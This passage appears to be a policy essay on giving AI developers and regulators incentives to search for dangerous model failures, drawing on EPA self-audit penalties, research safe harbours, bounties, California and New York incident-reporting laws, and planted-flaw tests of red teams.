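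This default improves the incentive to search in one respect. Once the safeguards are in place, the developer has much less to lose from further evidence that the model is dangerous, just as Malawi had less to lose by looking for Omicron once it was under a travel ban. Anthropic did continue to look for weaknesses. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met a goal of building an automated system at least as good at finding jailbreaks of its biological weapons classifiers as all its bug bounty participants combined.

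However, a developer has a reason to test whether the model is dangerous only if a good result could remove the safeguards. If no affordable test could rule out the danger, the developer must apply the same safeguards whether it tests thoroughly or not at all. The developer must also still rule out that the model has reached the next threshold. Anthropic had to determine that Claude Opus 4 did not need the stricter ASL-4 protections, and a bad result on that question could have been expensive.

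### The burden on safe systems

Default safeguards will burden some systems that never needed them. The classifiers sometimes block legitimate biology questions and add to the cost of running the model. The default may also become permanent. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge. It can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies end.

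An unnecessary safeguard may cost far less than a missing one. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerous, and safeguards would prevent $500 million of expected harm if it is. The safeguards are then worth $25 million on average, so society should accept them at a cost of $10 million even though they will probably be unnecessary. If the default were instead a delay that cost $300 million, the same 5% chance would not justify it.

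Anthropic's experience with ASL-3 supports this reply. The company says it could apply the protections at a reasonable cost, and it expected them to increase computing moderately. It also exempted some vetted users from the classifiers, which reduced the burden on legitimate researchers. These are the company's own judgements, and customers whose questions the classifiers wrongly blocked may have disagreed.

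Anthropic did not think the approach would work as well at higher levels. It warned that one company might be unable to apply some of the stricter safeguards alone, and rewrote the policy in February 2026. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. For more dangerous capabilities, the policy recommends that every leading developer make "a strong argument" that the risk is contained, but Anthropic does not commit to meeting that standard regardless of what its competitors do. It would delay development to meet the standard if it had clear evidence that no competitor was close to having a model as capable as its own.

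Part of the burden of proof is therefore now a recommendation. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi calls the new version a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time and outsiders have to trust the company's judgement of what counts as a strong argument.

Anthropic has still sometimes counted uncertainty against itself. In February 2026 the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling out a crossing had become harder and more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although its policy required such an analysis only for models that had crossed the threshold.

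*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November filing in which Anthropic determined that it had met the current version of this threshold, which concerns AI doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic based this decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. The day before, it had reported that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, but the difference may matter because the policy automatically requires outside review of a heavily redacted risk report only if the report covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. Otherwise, Anthropic must arrange a review only if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, asks for one.

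## Penalties, protections and rewards that encourage searching

A regulator that requires developers to prove their systems safe must also decide how to treat a developer that searches more than required and finds a serious flaw. Environmental regulators have faced this problem since the 1980s.

In the 1990s the Coors Brewing Company paid for a costly environmental review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. The state's health department sought more than $1 million in fines for emissions it would never have known about without the review. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, use the case to show why companies hesitate to check whether they are obeying the law.

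### Two decisions and one fine

In Pfaff and Sanchirico's model, a company may be harming the environment but can't know how, or how badly, until it investigates. It first decides whether to investigate, and then whether to fix what it finds. Investigating also creates documents and informs employees, which makes the regulator more likely to detect any harm the company leaves unfixed.

Suppose a harm costs society h and the company could fix it for c, which is less than h. Society wants the company to investigate if the cost of investigating is below

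h − c.

The company compares different amounts. If the regulator imposes a fine F and detects the harm with probability s when the company hasn't investigated, the company investigates only if the cost is below

s × F − c.

The two conditions match if s × F equals h. But once the company has investigated, the regulator detects the harm with a higher probability, r. The company then makes the right decision about fixing it only if r × F equals h. Because r is higher than s, no single fine can satisfy both equations.

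Pfaff and Sanchirico use detection probabilities of 30% after an investigation and 15% without one. The table applies these probabilities to a hypothetical harm of $10 million that would cost $6 million to fix.

| Fine | Expected fine if the company investigates but fixes nothing | Expected fine if it never investigates |
|---|---|---|
| $33.3 million in all cases | $10 million | $5 million |
| $66.7 million in all cases | $20 million | $10 million |
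| $33.3 million if it investigated, $66.7 million if not | $10 million | $10 million |

Under the first fine, the company would rather risk an expected fine of $5 million than pay $6 million for a repair, so it won't investigate even if investigating is free. The second fine makes investigating worthwhile here, but a company that had investigated would spend up to $20 million to remove $10 million of harm. And if a harm were too expensive to fix, investigating would only double the expected fine.

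A negligence rule, which fines a company only for harms that were worth fixing, removes this last problem. But the company in the example faces the same choice between $5 million and $6 million, so it still doesn't investigate.

The third row is Pfaff and Sanchirico's benchmark solution. The company expects to pay $10 million for an unfixed harm whether or not it investigated, so it investigates whenever investigating costs less than $4 million, which is also when investigating is worth its cost to society. A company that investigates gets the lower fine even if it neither fixes nor reports what it finds. The fine provides the incentive to fix, and the discount only offsets the greater risk of detection that investigating creates.

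### Judging search effort indirectly

A regulator usually can't see how hard a company searched, so Pfaff and Sanchirico propose three substitutes. The first is how the regulator found the violation. In their example, internal documents that reveal the violation contribute to 70% of detections at companies that investigated and 20% at companies that didn't. The regulator can therefore set a lower fine when such documents helped it and a much higher one when they didn't. The article gives the two fines as one third of the harm and eight times the harm, but the first must be one and a third times the harm for both kinds of company to expect to pay exactly the cost of the harm.

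An AI regulator could impose a lower fine when a developer's own test logs revealed the flaw than when an accident did. This would nearly reverse current practice, in which such logs can be used to prove that the developer knew about the flaw.

The second substitute is disclosure. In the example, the regulator would charge $10 million for a harm that the company reports and $66.7 million for one that the regulator has to find. Under these charges, a company that has investigated prefers to report. But it may report its minor violations to draw attention away from a serious one, and a company that never investigated might invent a moderate violation for the same reason.

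The third is *inverse negligence*, an extra fine for harms that the company would have fixed if it had known about them. It punishes ignorance of problems that were cheap to repair, whereas criminal law usually punishes a company more severely for knowing about a harm and not fixing it.

| Basis for the fine | What the regulator must learn about the company | What it must know about companies in general |
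|---|---|---|
| Search effort | How hard it searched | How much searching raises the chance of detection |
| How the regulator found the harm | Nothing beyond its own records | How searching affects at least two ways of detection |
| Disclosure | Whether its reports are truthful | How much searching raises the chance of detection |
| Inverse negligence | The harm it caused | The same, for harms worth fixing, and how repair costs vary with harm |

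Pfaff and Sanchirico are fairly optimistic about the last column. A company has a strong reason to lie about its own search, but less reason to lie in a survey of a whole industry, where its answer is one of many. That argument is weaker for advanced AI, because a survey would cover only a handful of leading developers, and each one's answer would noticeably affect the fines it might later pay. They also assume in their model that fines can be as large as necessary and that an investigation finds everything.

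### The EPA's Audit Policy

Since 1995, the EPA's Audit Policy has reduced civil penalties for companies that disclose their own violations. The EPA waives the part of the penalty that reflects the violation's severity, or "gravity", if the company found the violation through systematic checks, reported it within 21 days and corrected it, usually within 60 days. If the company found the violation some other way but met the other conditions, the EPA reduces that part by 75%. The EPA can still collect whatever the company gained by breaking the law. Repeat violations and those that caused serious harm don't qualify.

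The EPA cited the number of disclosures as a sign of success. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) examined what companies had disclosed, comparing 137 cases under the policy, which contained about 3,400 violations, with the cases the EPA brought through ordinary enforcement from 1994 to 1999.

| | Disclosed under the policy | Ordinary enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and record-keeping violations | 91.5% | 17.0% |
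| Average fine per violation, before any reduction | $5,674 | $17,800 in administrative cases |

The telephone company GTE disclosed that it had failed to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid at 229 sites. This case and two other large ones made up over 40% of the disclosed violations, but the pattern was much the same when the researchers counted only one violation per case.

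The structure of the discount may be part of the explanation. If a fraction x of the penalty is for gravity and the EPA would otherwise detect the violation with probability p, disclosing saves money only if x is greater than 1 − p. Gravity made up 98% of GTE's penalty, so disclosure was worthwhile if the company thought its chance of being detected was more than about 2%. For a factory that saved a lot of money by not installing pollution controls, gravity might make up only half the penalty, and disclosure would be worthwhile only if the factory thought that chance was more than 50%.

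This explanation may be weak, because the EPA has rarely tried to recover the economic benefit. According to Winston & Strawn's *EPA Announces Renewed Emphasis on Self-Disclosure of Violations*, it did so in fewer than 1% of over 10,500 disclosures. But companies could not rely on that leniency in advance, and those with the most to lose may not have disclosed their violations.

Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest other reasons. Paperwork violations may be cheaper to find, and a company that admits to illegal emissions may face private lawsuits. Some companies may also have found and fixed emissions without telling anyone, a success that wouldn't appear in the EPA's records.

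The policy's conditions may also matter. Under guidance from the EPA (2021), violations found through legally required monitoring generally don't qualify for reduced penalties, and permits to discharge into rivers require such monitoring. An AI regulator that copied this condition would give developers no discount for failures they found in compulsory tests, which are the tests where it most needs them to search thoroughly.

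The emphasis on paperwork has lasted. According to the National Law Review, about 55% of the violations since 1995 fall under a single law on reporting hazardous chemicals, and the total covers more than 10,000 organisations and nearly 28,000 facilities.

### Whether disclosers improved

Minor disclosures could still be a sign that a company has begun to check itself properly. Toffel and Short (2007), in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up*, tested this with Clean Air Act inspection records. They matched 688 facilities that had disclosed violations with about 19,300 that had not. Matched facilities were in the same industry and had identical records of inspections, violations and enforcement over the previous two years. They then compared how the two groups changed.

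After disclosing, facilities had about 20% fewer inspections a year than the matched group. Those with clean records had 27% fewer, while those with recent violations had no significant reduction. The odds of an inspection finding no violation also roughly doubled, which would raise a typical share of clean inspections from 85% to about 92%. That estimate is much less certain than the sample of 688 suggests, because only 53 disclosing facilities had the varied results that the matched comparison needed.

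Companies chose whether to disclose, and matching can't remove every difference between those that did and those that didn't. A factory that has just hired a better environmental manager might disclose old violations and then commit fewer new ones, even if the policy had no effect on it. Inspectors may also have been more lenient towards companies that had disclosed violations.

Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, partly addressed the question of leniency by counting accidents and other abnormal events that released toxic pollution, because these counts depend less on an inspector's attitude. The events also declined after disclosure, but the evidence was strong only for facilities with clean records. In the published version, Toffel and Short (2011) again conclude that disclosers improved their compliance and environmental performance. The policy therefore seems better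 at identifying companies that already take the rules seriously than at changing those that don't.

It is less clear what makes companies disclose. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently inspected or prosecuted them. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* (Stretesky, 2006) compared 551 companies that had disclosed violations with 551 that the authorities had caught, and found no evidence that inspections increased disclosure. The studies used different comparison groups. Every company in Stretesky's study had broken the law, whereas Short and Toffel examined which facilities come forward at all.

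### Safe harbours for outside researchers

A discount affects only the developer's own search. Outsiders can search too, but a developer can close their accounts or sue them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research. It also describes researchers choosing less sensitive subjects because they were unsure how companies would react. This evidence comes from informal discussions among people who did such research anyway, so it leaves out anyone who gave up.

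Longpre and colleagues propose two *safe harbours*, or promises not to punish people who test in good faith. A company offering the legal one would promise not to sue researchers under US laws on hacking and on bypassing copyright protection, and would waive any terms of service that forbid the research. A company offering the technical one would make reasonable efforts not to suspend researchers' accounts, provide independently reviewed access, and give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

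In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, respect users' privacy, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith. The promises would not cover criminal liability, because a company can't waive criminal law.

Several companies already protected research on ordinary security flaws, such as those that allow unauthorised access to accounts, but not research on jailbreaks or harmful answers. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some model safety research after reading a draft of the proposal, though Longpre and colleagues found the wording ambiguous. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) made the case to US policymakers, noting that Congress encourages bounties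 and protections for security research but not yet for AI safety research.

Companies have done more to widen access than to offer legal protection. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) notes that Anthropic gave one outside researcher the access of an employee, and that Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI had published the weights of their leading models. Anyone with the weights can run a model on their own computers, without an account that the developer could suspend. This is one reason so much outside research has used Meta's Llama models.

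These safe harbours apply to systems that are already public, so they can influence testing before release only indirectly, by making it more likely that someone will later find a flaw the developer missed. In the earlier search-effort example, raising this chance from 10% to 30% was enough to make searching profitable. But the developer bears the consequences of what outsiders find, so the developers with the most to hide are also the ones with the least reason to offer a safe harbour voluntarily.

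### Paying for failures

A *bounty* is a payment for each flaw that someone reports, such as Anthropic's payments for universal jailbreaks. The meningitis vaccine that WHO supplied was a similar reward, but it went to the country that had the outbreak.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, examined a larger version of the idea, in which AI companies must hire private regulators and the government pays those regulators for each unsafe company they catch. They concluded that this would fail. In their model, a regulator chooses whether to invest in good detection methods, and the companies see its choice before deciding how safely to behave. If good methods deter the companies from behaving unsafely, the regulator catches nobody and earns nothing, so it stops investing.

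They recommend paying every regulator and withdrawing the payment from any that misses unsafe behaviour it should have caught. The table shows what a regulator earns under each scheme if good methods cost 1, the payment is 1.2, and good methods catch an unsafe company 60% of the time while poor methods never do.

| How companies behave | Paid per catch: good methods | Paid per catch: poor methods | Paid unless it misses: good methods | Paid unless it misses: poor methods |
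|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safely only if the methods are good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

The second scheme rewards good methods only in the case shown in the first row. If the companies always behave safely, a careless regulator earns more because it has nothing to miss, so regulators may become complacent. If the companies are always unsafe, even a good regulator misses too much to keep its payment reliably, and the payment would have to rise to about 2.8 before investing made sense. The scheme also can't replace the government's own monitoring, because the government has to discover the failures that private regulators missed.

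Red teams are in a somewhat different position, because a developer can't remove unknown flaws just by learning that a good team is coming. But a team whose pay depends entirely on its findings would still earn less as the system got safer. A fixed salary with a deduction for serious flaws that others find later would avoid that.

Insurers could provide a similar incentive. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers require or run red teaming and use the results to set prices. A customer would prefer an easy test, because a good score would lower its premium, but the insurer has a reason to insist on a hard one, because it pays for the accidents that the test failed to predict. This works only for harms that the policy covers, and Trout and colleagues think the most extreme risks would need special institutions and government support.

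### Incident reporting in California and New York

AI law has so far relied more on compulsory reporting than on rewards. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of advanced AI to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours from 1 January 2027. The RAISE Act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

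In both states, the deadline for reporting an incident runs from when the developer learns of it. A shorter deadline gives regulators earlier warning of what developers know, but it doesn't encourage developers to learn more, because a developer that never searches its records has nothing to report.

SB 53 may still penalise a company that doesn't look for failures, because it fines companies for breaking their published safety frameworks. A company that promised a test and skipped it could be liable, but it writes its own framework and can promise less testing next time. The table compares the laws with the other schemes.

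| Scheme | Consequence of not looking | Consequence of hiding a known failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fines tied to search effort | A higher fine if the harm comes to light | No extra fine |
| EPA Audit Policy | No discount | No discount |
| Paying private regulators unless they miss something | Loss of payment for a missed failure | Loss of payment |
| SB 53 | A possible fine if the framework promised the test | A possible fine |
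| RAISE Act | No direct penalty | A fine of up to $1 million for a first violation |

The EPA's 21-day disclosure period begins when any employee has information that would lead a prudent person to believe a violation may have occurred, whatever the employee concluded. Under such a rule, a developer could not claim that it had discovered nothing because its lawyers had not read alarming logs, but it could still avoid creating the logs.

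Trout and colleagues recommend combining compulsory disclosure of severe incidents with a voluntary, anonymous database for other incidents, modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation. Anonymity makes it less risky to report a failure, so it should also make it less risky to find one. However, the evidence for the aviation model is weaker than its reputation suggests. Toffel and Short cite a 2004 government review, which noted that there was still no formal national method for measuring the programme's effectiveness almost thirty years after it began.

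### Leniency, trivial findings and faked effort

Critics of leniency argue that it lets guilty companies escape punishment. By 2000, 21 US states had passed laws that kept companies' environmental audits out of court, and some also gave immunity for violations that companies found and corrected. The EPA called such laws "secrecy and amnesty" and threatened to withdraw regulatory powers from states that adopted them. If a company expects immunity for whatever it finds, it has less reason to prevent violations.

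Pfaff and Sanchirico's benchmark avoids this by raising fines for companies that didn't search rather than forgiving those that did. A regulator can also waive the punishment but take back the profit. A developer that earned $30 million by releasing an unsafe system early could lose the $30 million but avoid a further fine by reporting the flaw. The EPA's rule denying the discount in cases of serious harm is harder to defend for AI. It keeps the worst offenders from benefiting, but it also removes the discount for the failures that regulators most want developers to find. Regulators could instead let a developer keep the discount for a serious flaw that it reports before anyone is hurt.

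Bounties have the opposite weakness, because they can attract many findings that hardly matter. Suppose a company pays $500 for a minor flaw that takes an hour to find, and $20,000 for a serious one that a researcher has a 20% chance of finding in 100 hours. Searching for minor flaws earns $500 an hour, while searching for serious ones earns $40 on average. To make the two equally profitable, the company would have to raise the payment for a serious flaw to $250,000 or cut the payment for a minor one to $40. The EPA's experience suggests that regulators should also stop treating the number of disclosures as a measure of success.

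The hardest objection is that a company can fake effort more easily than results. It can buy computing time, hire a large team and write a long report without looking where it might find dangerous failures. Toffel and Short argue that a sign of good behaviour is reliable only if it is too hard for bad companies to imitate, and that most voluntary programmes are too easy to join. Disclosing a violation is more convincing because it invites scrutiny, but even that seemed to predict improvement only for companies with good records.

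Pfaff and Sanchirico's first substitute is fairly hard to fake, since a company can't easily document a real violation it hasn't found. A regulator can also test the search with known flaws, as Kaur recommends for red teams. Suppose it plants 20 flaws in a copy of the system and requires the developer's team to find at least 10. A team with an 80% chance of finding each flaw would almost always succeed, while one with a 10% chance would succeed less than once in 100,000 tries. The planted flaws must resemble the real ones, and the developer must use the same team and effort on the system it plans to release.
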